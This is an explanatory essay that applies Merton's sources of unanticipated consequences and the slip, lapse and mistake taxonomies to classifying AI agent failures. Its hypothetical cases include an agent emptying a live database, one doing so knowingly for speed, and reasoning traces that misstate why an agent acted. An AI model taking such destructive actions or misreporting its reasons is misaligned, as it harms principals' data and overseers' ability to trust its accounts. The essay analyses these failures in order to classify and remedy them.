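# Merton's Sources of Unanticipated Consequences and Human-Error Taxonomies as Ways to Classify AI Agent Failures

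## What does it take to classify an AI agent's failure?

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published a list of reasons deliberate action has consequences the actor did not foresee. Decades later, psychologists and engineers who studied accidents classified human errors by what went wrong between intending to do something and doing it. Both kinds of list are about people, but AI agents now delete files, send messages and change software on people's behalf, and when one does damage, somebody has to work out what kind of failure it was.

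An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on the world. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) drew on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a human-error scheme for coding the causes of aviation accidents, and proposed a similar scheme for agents. Nobody seems to have applied Merton's list to agents yet.

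### How an agent works, and what it leaves behind

Most agents run on the same simple cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program assembles a text from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request. The model reads this text and writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The program carries out any tool request, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the full text back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message with no tool request. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, find the same core design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for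 AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

When an agent fails, the damage usually comes from its tool calls and not from its closing message, in which the model may report that the work is done. The model's information about the particular task comes from the text that the program sends it, so a fact missing from that text can't inform its actions unless it calls a tool that fetches it.

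The log is the stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Ezell and colleagues describe a full log as containing the prompts, any outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning and actions, the surrounding program's inputs and outputs, and timestamps. Investigators often have much less. Public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs. Companies also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they normally stored nothing.

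The log includes the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. The trace may not show what caused the action, even though it is the obvious place to look for an explanation, and it may not be readable. In the Codex records that Bolin prints, the reasoning appears as a short summary next to an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

A model's context window is the limited text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens, but long tasks can exceed even that. Developers usually handle this with compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the context window with a summary to free room. In most agents, the model writes the summary itself and then continues from it. The full history can stay in storage, but it is no longer in the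 model's context. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that nobody makes a fresh summary of the full history for every new query because, with 800,000 tokens of history, each summary would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

When an agent's session is compacted into a summary, some kinds of information are lost more often than others. In a small demonstration in *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an agent read eight long research reviews, and compaction reduced the session to about 2,800 tokens. The summary kept all three of the main facts that He checked for and none of the three obscure ones. This was a single run with only six facts, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of instructions, which is more worrying. Agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under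 three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original or wrapped around it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

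Yet the two models with million-token windows scored about the same no matter how early compaction happened. Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information is stored. An agent can reread its half-finished work from the disk, but a prohibition that the user typed at the start exists only in the context window. So an agent can lose the prohibition and still do the task well. An investigator who reads the log from the top and finds the rule could then conclude that the agent ignored it, when the rule may have been missing from the model's context for hours. This is hard to check with Codex, because the item that replaces the old conversation after compaction is also encrypted.

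### What a label can describe

Suppose a company asks its agent to clear the test database before a new round of trials. The agent runs a command that successfully empties the live database instead, deleting all the customers' orders.

"Emptied the wrong database" describes an observed event and "lost the customers' orders" describes its consequence, but neither identifies the process that produced the event. Several different processes could have done so. The model may have chosen the test database but written the live one's name in the command. A settings file may have listed the live database's address under "test", in which case every step went as planned. Or the user may have explained at the outset which of two similarly named databases held the orders, and compaction then dropped the explanation. The log would contain the same command in each case. These causes can also combine with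 earlier ones. For example, a misleading settings file does no harm unless somebody has also given the agent a password for the live database.

Human-error researchers call an error's visible form its phenotype and the cognitive cause behind it its genotype, terms borrowed from biology (Bolton, 2017, *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*). Erik Hollnagel's 1993 taxonomy classifies errors by phenotype, such as leaving out an action, repeating one, or performing one that was not in the plan. James Reason's 1990 taxonomy classifies them by genotype, such as a failure of attention in the middle of a familiar task. Bolton reports that engineers have mostly used Hollnagel's taxonomy to build monitors that detect errors as they happen, and Reason's to understand which features of a system's design make errors more likely.

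The phenotype is only partly visible, because an observer has to know the plan to recognize an "unplanned action." A pilot or a nurse works from a procedure written in advance, but an agent often makes up its plan as it goes, so the observer has to reconstruct the plan before deciding whether an action departed from it.

Failures are easiest to label by their consequences, which are also how most of them are noticed. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators follow, defines an AI incident by its harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. But harm is a poor guide to cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one following unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A scheme that records only the collision and the injuries would put them in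 the same category. The same cause can also lead to different harms. If the company had copied its live database an hour earlier, the same command from the same cause would have lost at most an hour's orders, and perhaps no one outside the company would have heard of it.

Merton and the error researchers are both after the process, but they ask different questions about it. Merton asks why the actor did not foresee a consequence, and his answers range from ignorance to a concern with the immediate result that shuts out thought of any other. The error taxonomies ask where the action departed from the intention, or, if the action went as intended, where the plan departed from the goal. (Slips and lapses are departures of the first sort and mistakes of the second.)

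In the case of the mislabelled settings file, the second question is easy to answer. The action matched the plan, but the plan did not fit the goal. Answering Merton's question requires knowing what the agent could have found out about the database before emptying it, and whether anything in the situation gave it reason to look. His question also applies only when the action has had a consequence. An agent that types the wrong name and gets an error message has still made a slip, even though nothing has happened that anyone needed to foresee.

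### Four tests of a classification

Anyone can invent categories, so we need a way to tell good ones from bad. *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis*, by Wiegmann and Shappell, the psychologists who developed HFACS, uses four criteria for an error framework: reliability, comprehensiveness, diagnosticity and usability. Much the same criteria apply to agent failures. The categories should cover the failures, separate them from one another, produce agreement between coders, and help people choose a remedy.

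A taxonomy has full coverage if every failure fits one of its classes. Bolton tests his own taxonomy for coverage by checking that it can account for all of Hollnagel's phenotypes and Reason's slips. This test is too easy to pass on its own, because a class called "other" covers everything. A class so broad that it includes most failures is nearly as bad.

Separation requires that a failure fit only one class. Whether a scheme meets this requirement depends on whether the coder is labelling whole accidents or single acts. Wiegmann and Shappell had five flight instructors code more than 14,500 accidents in general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying outside the airlines. Of the fatal accidents that involved aircrew error, about 82% included a skill error, 36% a decision error and 32% a violation of the rules. The figures add up to far more than 100% because most accidents have several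 causes, as a footnote in the book points out. This overlap is not a fault in the scheme, since an accident can contain a bad decision and then a clumsy manoeuvre, and each deserves its own label. Separation fails when two classes fit the same act equally well and the definitions don't settle which to use.

The third test is whether two people who code the same failures independently choose the same classes. Counting how often they agree is not enough, since two people labelling at random would agree some of the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

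kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Say two coders sort 100 failures into slips and mistakes and agree on 80. If each coder calls half the cases slips, by chance they would both say "slip" in a quarter of the cases and "mistake" in another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

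The same 80 agreements can produce a much lower kappa. Suppose each coder calls 90 of the 100 cases slips. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. All 80 agreements are on slips, and the coders never agree that a case is a mistake. A paper that reports only "80% agreement" could be describing either situation.

People can apply human-error schemes consistently. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers with data on how consistently people apply HFACS, and most of the papers reported acceptable levels. Two of the three reviewers created the scheme. Even a high kappa (agreement beyond chance) only shows that the coders read the evidence the same way. If a reasoning trace gives a plausible but false account of why the agent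 acted, two careful coders may both believe it and agree on the wrong class.

The last test is whether the class helps anyone choose a remedy. Wiegmann and Shappell write in *Human Factors Analysis of Postaccident Data* that most accident reporting systems were not based on any theory of human error, which made it extremely difficult to identify what to change. Classes can also show that a remedy is not working. In the early 1990s the US Navy and Marine Corps trained their aircrews in coordination and communication, and early assessments were so encouraging that some officials suggested spending the training money on fuel or aircraft parts instead. When coders classified the accidents with HFACS in the late 1990s, they found that about 60% still involved a breakdown in crew coordination, almost exactly the same proportion as in the year before the fleet-wide programme began.

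The emptied database shows that the right fix can depend on the class of failure. If the model wrote the wrong name into a sound plan, the company could have the tool display its target and wait for confirmation. That would do little if the settings file was mislabelled, because the confirmation screen might well show the word "test". In that case, the company needs to correct the file. If compaction dropped the user's explanation, the fix is to keep such explanations in a file that the agent rereads after every summary. If the company recorded the failure only as "agent deleted production data", it would have no reason to choose one fix over another.

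## What are Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences?

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), Merton sought a general explanation of how deliberate acts can have results that people did not expect. Many earlier thinkers had noticed that such acts have results nobody planned, and his first footnote names Machiavelli, Adam Smith, Marx and Max Weber among them. But they had used different terms, and anyone who attributed the results to Providence or fate had no need to look for another explanation.

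Merton deals mostly with isolated acts, because whole systems of interlocking action would bring further complications. The acts must be purposive, by which he means that they involve a motive and a choice between alternatives. He takes the purposes as given and leaves their origin to psychologists. He doesn't assume that the actor is rational or has a clear purpose in mind, and he suspects that aims are more often hazy. A hunch can succeed, and someone who picks the means most likely to work on the available evidence can still fail, so a surprising result doesn't by itself show that anybody reasoned badly.

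An unanticipated consequence is any outcome the actor did not foresee, whether good or bad. Suppose an agent clears out a test database and unexpectedly frees disk space that another program needed. That counts as an unanticipated consequence, but nobody would file an incident report about it. Applying Merton's list only to incidents therefore leaves out good outcomes that he also set out to explain.

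### Ignorance, chance and the cost of finding out

Merton starts with the most obvious obstacle, the state of the actor's knowledge. People predict what an act will do by remembering what similar acts did, but the cases are only roughly similar. In human affairs, the same act can have a range of consequences when repeated, and even someone who knows how often each one happens can't tell which will come this time. Merton calls it a paradox that experience guides us only on the assumption that past and present cases are alike, when in fact they differ. If a difference affects the outcome and the actor doesn't correct for it, the outcome won't be the expected one. An actor who notices a difference can expect to be surprised, but can't work out the size or direction of the surprise unless some general rule covers the difference.

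He then describes "chance consequences", which arise from so many interacting circumstances that no one can predict them. His test is whether even a rough prediction would require exact knowledge of many particular facts as well as general principles. He says chance should perhaps be separate from ignorance, because ignorance concerns what the actor knows, while chance concerns what anyone could conceivably know. An agent that deletes a folder without listing its contents is ignorant, since one command would have shown it what was inside. If the damage also depends on a power cut, a half-finished backup and a typing error in another office, it is closer to chance. Merton doesn't say exactly how to separate the two.

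People often act in ignorance because they can't wait until they know more. Merton makes no distinction between situations that demand immediate action and those that only seem to, because in both the actor goes ahead half-informed. Even when nothing is urgent, learning more takes time and energy that have other uses, so Merton remarks that an economy of social engineers is no more practicable than an economy of laundrymen. He criticizes people who praise action and despise study, but agrees that there are economic limits to how long it makes sense to wait for uncertainty to be removed. There is also a psychological limit, which he illustrates with Hamlet, whose forethought stops him from acting at all. An actor can therefore be ignorant of a consequence and still have been right not to investigate it.

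### Merton's error

Error in Merton's sense can occur in any phase of an action. The actor may misjudge the present situation, wrongly infer from it what will happen, choose the wrong course of action, or carry out the chosen course badly.

The emptied database can illustrate all four. The agent might misjudge the situation by mistaking the live database for the test one. It might correctly see that the test database is idle but misjudge the future by inferring that nobody will need it before the job is finished. It might get all the facts right but choose to delete everything when removing last week's trial data would have been enough. Or it might choose well but write the wrong name in the command.

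Merton lists faulty execution but says almost nothing more about it. He is more interested in habit. People assume that what worked before will work again. Because this is usually true, the assumption becomes a routine they follow without deliberation. They stop noticing that the procedure worked only under particular conditions, and when those conditions change, they carry on as before.

People can also err by attending to only part of the situation. For Merton, this ranges from simple neglect, where they don't examine the situation thoroughly, to pathological obsession, where they refuse or are unable to consider certain elements of the problem. He also includes wish-fulfilment, where strong feelings distort a person's picture of the situation and of what is likely to happen next, so that they respond to imaginary conditions.

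Merton's categories of ignorance and error can overlap. An agent that trusts a mislabelled settings file lacks an important fact, which is ignorance, and also misjudges its situation, which is error. Merton gives no rule for choosing between the two.

### Immediacy of interest and basic values

Merton calls his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest". The actor cares so much about the immediate result that he doesn't consider other results of the same act. Those results can be good, as in Merton's example of Adam Smith's investor, who puts his capital where it will earn him the most and unintentionally raises the income of the whole society. Another example is birth control practised for economic reasons. The couples get the savings they wanted, but their children also have fewer siblings, and if enough couples do the same, the population grows more slowly.

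Merton saw that this source is odd, because a person who badly wants a result has every reason to study the situation carefully. In practice, intense desire produces emotional bias, and the person calculates lopsidedly or not at all. The act may suit the immediate goal and still damage other things the person values but isn't thinking about at the time.

Later writers often make this sound more deliberate than Merton did. The business writer Rob Norton, in an encyclopedia entry published by Econlib, describes someone who wants the intended result so much that he purposefully ignores any unintended effects. The historian Muller, who studied under Merton, uses nearly the same words in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, but then describes a "structured inattention" produced by urgency, which is much closer to the 1936 text. In Merton's version, the person doesn't think of the other effects. Someone who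 ignores an effect on purpose must already suspect that it is coming, so it is hardly unanticipated.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an actor overlooked consequences because of an intense interest or only to save time. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer science researchers about whether they consider the unintended consequences of their own inventions. The researchers generally thought it important but rarely did it. The main barriers were the lack of any formal method and an academic culture that puts fast progress and publication first. Suppose two researchers publish on schedule without having thought about possible harm. One may have judged that a month of forecasting wasn't worth the delay, which is economising on time, and Merton discusses that under ignorance. The other may have been so intent on the next paper that the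 question never arose, which is immediacy of interest.

Basic values also keep people from considering further consequences, here because people feel that a fundamental value requires them to act. They are satisfied to have done their duty, whatever the results. In Merton's example, taken from Weber's study of the Protestant ethic, ascetic Protestants worked hard and consumed little because their faith demanded it. This led them to accumulate wealth, which then weakened their asceticism. Merton thinks the pattern is general. An act performed for one value has effects in other areas of social life, which the actor ignored, and because those areas are connected, the effects can change the value itself.

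### Self-defeating predictions

The last source is public prediction itself. People who hear a forecast may change what they do, so that the forecast fails. Forecasters tacitly assume that other things will stay equal, but publishing a forecast changes the situation it describes. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect the comet's orbit. Marx predicted that wealth would become concentrated and the masses more miserable, and Merton argues that this prediction influenced what happened. Socialist preaching helped to spread organised labour, workers began to bargain collectively, and the trend that Marx had described slowed down.

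*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes a standard case from the philosophical literature, in which an agricultural economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. Farmers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, so the glut never happens.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for this. *Performative Prediction* (2023), by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, describes two results from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections. They argued that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that equals the outcome it causes, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose that announcing a wheat price of *p* dollars leads to an actual price of 9 − *p*/2, because a low forecast discourages planting and raises the price. A forecast of $4 is then wrong because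 it leads to a price of $7, but a forecast of $6 is correct because it leads to a price of $6.

If the reaction changes abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no such number. For example, if all drivers take a road whenever the forecast is "clear" and avoid it whenever the forecast is "jammed", either forecast will turn out false. Harel concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

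Merton believed that this source was peculiar to human conduct. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disputed that in 1956 with the example of a guided missile: a computer predicts that the missile will miss, the prediction triggers a correction, and the missile hits. He argued the point again in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”* (1963). Harel takes a middle position. He holds that the phenomenon requires agents, beings that act on their beliefs to reach their goals, and that these have in fact been human but need not be. On this view, an AI agent could qualify if its use of a forecast amounts to believing it.

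Muller points out that historians tend to overlook successful warnings because nothing happens when a warning works. An investigator who draws cases from a database of incidents will tend to overlook them for the same reason.

### Why later writers count differently

Merton never states how many sources there are, and his readers disagree. Norton counts five. In *Solving Society's Big Ills, A Small Step* (2016), Ravi Kashyap draws on Norton's entry but lists four, leaving out basic values. Muller names ignorance, error and immediacy of interest, and treats the self-defeating prophecy as a separate idea. In *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015), Mica says there are five but lists six, because she counts complexity as a separate source. In *Sociology as Analysis of the Unintended* (2018), she mentions ignorance, error and complexity when describing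 the conventional approach.

Most of this comes from Merton's wording. He numbers error and immediacy of interest as the second and third factors. He introduces basic values by comparing them with interest, so a hasty reader can mistake the two for one factor. He calls the self-defeating prediction one other "circumstance" that stands in the way of planning, which makes it sound like an addition to the list. He says only that chance should "perhaps" be separate from ignorance.

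In a footnote to the paper, Merton promised a book on the subject. According to Norton, he worked on it over the next sixty years and left it unfinished when he died in 2003. Meanwhile, other sociologists responded to the list in different ways. Mica reviewed their work and found that some accepted the list, while others extended it, absorbed it into a larger theory, changed its subject or replaced it with another author's classification. They made little reference to one another, which helps to explain why no agreed version emerged.

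Merton warns before he begins that the sources are factors, and that none of them explains any concrete case by itself. He does imagine a case in which ignorance is the only obstacle, but as a simplification, to show how much ignorance alone can do. Since a case doesn't have to go into exactly one class, the number of sources matters less than it otherwise would.

In the case of the mislabelled settings file, the agent did not know that the label was wrong. It may also have trusted the label out of something like habit, if the file had always been right before, and a request to finish before the afternoon's trials may have kept it from considering a check. A coder who has to pick one of these explanations discards the other two, and a second coder may well pick a different one even if both read the evidence the same way.

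The list works better if coders answer a separate yes-or-no question about each factor and agreement is measured on each one. The percentages will then add up to more than 100, as they did for the aviation accidents. The test of separation becomes whether coders can tell the factors apart when several are present. The boundary between ignorance and error in Merton's sense is unclear, which suggests that they will sometimes struggle. Every unforeseen result also involves something the actor didn't know, so a bare "yes" to the ignorance question gives an investigator very little information.

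### Unintended but foreseen

Most people now say "unintended consequences" where Merton said "unanticipated". In 2015 Frank de Zwart, a scholar of public administration, argued that this change in wording also changes the meaning. Nobody can intend what they don't foresee, so an unanticipated consequence is always unintended, but an unintended consequence may have been foreseen. Doctors who prescribe a drug, for example, expect side effects that they don't want but accept for the sake of the cure.

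| | Foreseen | Not foreseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Intended** | The act achieves its purpose | Impossible |
| **Not intended** | The actor expects the result, doesn't want it, and accepts it | Merton's subject |

When writers use "unintended" for both cells of the bottom row, they obscure the results that somebody foresaw and chose to accept. De Zwart's most striking example is China's one-child policy. In 2010, 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. Research he cites indicates that officials foresaw the shortage of girls, went ahead with the policy, and kept the subject out of public debate. Scholars still regularly describe the missing girls as an unintended consequence, implying that nobody foresaw it. De Zwart concedes that foresight has to be shown case by case, but he objects that the usual term discourages people from asking whether anyone foresaw the result.

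Merton was partly responsible for the confusion. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably. By then he was trying to explain why social practices persist, and intention mattered more to him because he wanted to separate the effects that people intend from useful effects that they neither intend nor recognise. "Unintended" became the more common word partly because the book was so influential, and partly because it sounds closer to "unwanted", and most writers on the subject are concerned with unwanted consequences. When de Zwart searched Google Scholar, "unintended consequences" returned about 110,000 results and "unanticipated consequences" about 15,100.

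Norton's encyclopedia entry shows how easily unintended consequences get confused with unanticipated ones. He illustrates immediacy of interest with the American rule that a new drug must be shown to be effective as well as safe, which he blames for delays that lead to deaths. He then adds that regulators and legislators now foresee this and accept it. That means the example doesn't fit anything on Merton's list, which covers only sources of unanticipated consequences.

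Do and colleagues chose the broader word "unintended" to include harms that researchers could have foreseen and did nothing about. They also quote a warning from Parvin and Pollock that the term lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". A broad term may do no harm when starting a conversation about responsibility, but it is poorly suited to working out why something went wrong, because failing to see the damage coming and seeing it but going ahead need different remedies.

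Merton hardly addresses the actor who foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway. He treats intended and anticipated outcomes together, as results that the actor finds relatively desirable, even if only as the lesser of two evils. Suppose an agent correctly predicted that emptying a database would lose the last hour's orders, and did it anyway because the task called for speed. None of Merton's sources accounts for that loss. An investigator would have to look instead at how the agent weighed the orders against the deadline and what its principal had told it about such choices.

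## How do slips, lapses and mistakes relate to skills, rules and knowledge?

Merton mentions faulty execution only in passing, but it later became one of the main subjects of psychologists and engineers who studied error. Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic research laboratory, classified human actions by whether people control them through practised skill, by following a rule, or by reasoning. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason classified errors by what went wrong between the intention and the result. Reason combined the two approaches in 1990, and many later schemes, including HFACS, build on the combination.

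### Rasmussen's three levels

Rasmussen's 1983 version of the levels describes normal behaviour as well as errors. At the skill level, a person carries out a practised routine with hardly any conscious attention. At the rule level, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored if-then rule. At the knowledge level, no stored rule fits, so the person needs a mental model of how the system works to predict what different actions would do. The name is a little confusing, because people work at the knowledge level when they don't already know what to do.

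The levels also differ in how people use information. Rasmussen's example is a flowmeter, a dial that shows how much liquid is passing through a pipe. An operator who has to keep the flow steady watches the needle and adjusts the valve whenever the needle drifts. She treats the needle's position as a *signal*, a quantity she tracks continuously without thinking about what it means.

Later she shuts the valve. She has learned that the needle should then drop to the bottom of the dial, and that if it doesn't, the meter needs recalibrating. The needle stops a little short, so she recalibrates the meter. Now the needle's position is a *sign*, a cue she uses to choose which rule to apply. She can follow the rule without knowing why meters drift.

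The needle still doesn't drop. She has no rule for this, so she has to work out what the reading implies. If the valve is shut and the meter is accurate, liquid must be getting through, perhaps because of a leak. The reading is now a *symbol*, a fact about the plant that she can reason from.

The dial was the same throughout, so the level depends on what the operator does with the information. Simpler examples can obscure this. Surfing Complexity's 2026 blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* uses a thermometer as its example of a signal, a traffic light for a sign and a software error log for a symbol. But an engineer who restarts the program whenever a familiar line appears in the log is treating that line as a sign.

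Moving from signs to symbols is hard, especially in an emergency. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one operator told Congress he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

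### Norman's and Reason's division by intention

Norman and Reason start from what the person meant to do. In a slip, the person has a sound plan but carries it out incorrectly. In a lapse, the person forgets an intention or a step. In a mistake, the person follows the plan as intended, but the plan doesn't suit the goal.

In 1981, Norman explained slips using schemas, which are stored patterns for familiar actions that start when something triggers them. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) summarises how this can go wrong. For example, an unwanted schema may start, or the right one may fade before its turn or start at the wrong moment.

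Reason turned the division by intention into a series of questions. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, he asks them in this order:

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the movement was involuntary, and Reason doesn't count it as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person had a slip or a lapse.
3. Did the actions achieve the goal? If not, the plan was probably inadequate, and the person made a mistake.

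He illustrates the types with four cases from medicine. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who means to give a dose on time but forgets and gives it late has had a lapse. Another doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems. She has made a mistake, because she writes the dose she intended but her plan is wrong. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because he doesn't know that kidney patients need it adjusted has also made a mistake, although from the outside the missing adjustment looks just like a lapse.

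The question about the goal is the least reliable of the three, because results depend partly on luck. A doctor who uses the wrong formula may hit on a safe dose by accident, and a good plan may fail because of something nobody could have controlled. Reason's 1990 definition of error excludes failures due to chance, and in 2008 he wrote only that a failed plan is "likely" to be a mistake. To apply the label "mistake" properly, a coder has to judge the plan by what the person could have known when making it.

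Norman and Reason also draw the line between slips and mistakes in slightly different places. Norman counts some failures in forming an intention as slips, including mode errors, where a person misjudges what state a machine is in. Suppose someone types a sentence into a text editor without realising that it is in command mode, and the keystrokes delete half a page. She typed what she planned to, so by Reason's questions this is a mistake.

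### The Generic Error-Modelling System

Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS) brought together research on slips and research on mistakes, which had developed separately. He presents it in *Performance levels and error types*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*. He assigns slips and lapses to Rasmussen's skill level and divides mistakes between the rule and knowledge levels. The doctor with the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake, because she picked the wrong procedure from those she had. Reason calls the junior doctor's mistake knowledge-based, because he didn't understand how kidney disease affects the dose.

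GEMS also describes how people move between levels:

1. A person carries out a routine at the skill level and checks now and then that it is going to plan. As long as it is, the routine continues.
2. If a check turns up a problem, the person moves to the rule level and looks for a familiar pattern. If there is one, they apply the rule that goes with it. When that solves the problem, they return to the routine. When it doesn't, they look for another pattern.
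3. If they run out of rules, they move to the knowledge level. Even here they first look for an analogy with some problem they have solved before, because that would give them a rule to use. Failing that, they work out from their mental model what is wrong and what might fix it.
4. They try the fix and watch what happens. If it works, they go back to the routine, and if not, they revise their diagnosis.

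Johnson writes in *Building on Rasmussen's Work* that people typically work at the skill level until they detect an error, and at the rule or knowledge level afterwards. Slips and lapses therefore tend to happen before anyone has noticed a problem, while mistakes tend to happen when someone is trying to solve one.

The operator at the flowmeter could go wrong at any of these stages. She could turn the neighbouring valve by accident, which is a slip, or forget to reopen her own valve after the check, which is a lapse. She would make a rule-based mistake if she recalibrated a meter that was accurate, and a knowledge-based mistake if she then reasoned that the leak was in one pipe when it was in another.

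### How rules fail, and why familiar ones win

Reason lists three ways a rule can lead to a mistake. A person can misapply a good rule, like a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic, assumes flu and misses meningitis. A person can apply a bad rule. Shortly before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician rewiring a signal box bent the old wires back instead of removing them, as he habitually did. Or a person can fail to apply a good rule, for instance by skipping a standard procedure.

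The junior doctor's case is less clear than Reason suggests, because a coder could defend calling the mistake either rule-based or knowledge-based. Reason reserves the knowledge-based label for new situations in which people have run out of rules and must improvise. But the junior doctor probably didn't notice anything new. If he prescribed the standard dose as he would for anyone else, he misapplied a good rule out of ignorance.

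People misapply good rules for several reasons, and the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces Reason's 1990 list of them. The first exception to a rule is dangerous because the rule has never failed before. Later exceptions may come with "countersigns", cues that the rule doesn't apply, but people have to pick these out from irrelevant cues and cues that the rule does apply. There may also be too much information to take in. Finally, a rule gets stronger each time it works, so people use a strong rule even when a weaker one fits the situation better.

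According to Reason, correct action requires attention, memory, knowledge and clear information from the senses, and when one of these is incomplete, the mind fills the gap with whatever response is frequent and familiar in that setting. He thinks nearly all errors involve something like this, but filling the gap this way is usually sensible. Suppose that of the last 500 feverish children a doctor saw, 499 had flu and one had meningitis. If a new child's symptoms are equally common in both illnesses, they don't change the odds, and flu is by far the best guess.

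Suppose the child also has a rash that is 100 times as common in meningitis as in flu. The odds of meningitis rise from 1:499 to 100:499, or about one chance in six, which is far too high for the doctor to send the child home. But a doctor who has already settled on flu may not look for a rash. The familiar rule is the best guess while the cues are ambiguous, but applying it can stop people from looking for the cue that would settle the matter.

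Familiar routines can take over in the same way at the skill level. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", in which a person carries out a well-practised sequence from another activity. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

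### Violations

People also break rules on purpose. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour*, another chapter of the 2008 book, Reason describes violations as usually deliberate, but says the person doesn't intend the harm that sometimes follows, except in cases of sabotage or terrorism. He attributes errors mainly to problems with information, such as not noticing, forgetting or not knowing, and violations to motives and the social setting, such as managers pressing their staff to finish on time.

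Skipping a standard procedure can be an error or a violation. A technician may forget a step, or may never have learned that it was required. Or he may know it is required and skip it because his shift ends in ten minutes. The work record could look the same in each case.

Broken rules and slips can contribute to the same accident. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators were testing a way to keep the emergency cooling pumps running in a power failure for the two or three minutes before the standby diesel generators could take over. They broke rules during the test, and Reason describes them as caught in a double bind. He also mentions that an operator handled a control wrongly, a slip that was necessary but not sufficient for the explosion.

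### The types in real incidents

*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) applied both classifications to airline pilots' reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme. Pilots have a strong incentive to use it, because a prompt report can spare them the penalty for breaking a rule unintentionally. Alexander reviewed 1,091 reports from 1988 to 1996 about passenger flights on eleven types of aircraft. She kept the 245 that described a specific crew error and how someone noticed it, and left out intentional violations. Two researchers coded each report independently and discussed any differences until they agreed.

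In one of the slips, a captain understood that he was to descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000. In one of the lapses, a captain meant to level off at 10,000 feet, but his first officer distracted him and he kept climbing. In one of the mistakes, a captain who was new to the aircraft waited for an automatic voice to call out 30 and 20 feet before he raised the nose for landing. He didn't realise that the voice stays silent if the aircraft is descending too fast, and he landed very hard.

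| By intention | Errors | By level | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | 49 (20%) | Skill | 185 (76%) |
| Lapses | 101 (41%) | Rule | 35 (14%) |
| Mistakes | 94 (39%) | Knowledge | 24 (10%) |

The two halves of the table are inconsistent under GEMS. Reason puts every mistake at the rule or knowledge level, but the coders found only 59 errors at those levels and 94 mistakes in total, so they must have placed at least 35 mistakes at the skill level. One likely reason is that many mistakes came from misunderstandings between pilots and air traffic controllers. A pilot who mishears an altitude and then dials it in as usual is following a wrong plan, so he has made a mistake. But he hasn't misapplied a rule or reasoned badly about a new problem, so GEMS has no obvious category for his error.

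*Prescribing errors by junior doctors* (2019) addressed a similar gap in medicine by adding a category for communication errors to Reason's types. Some errors still fitted more than one type.

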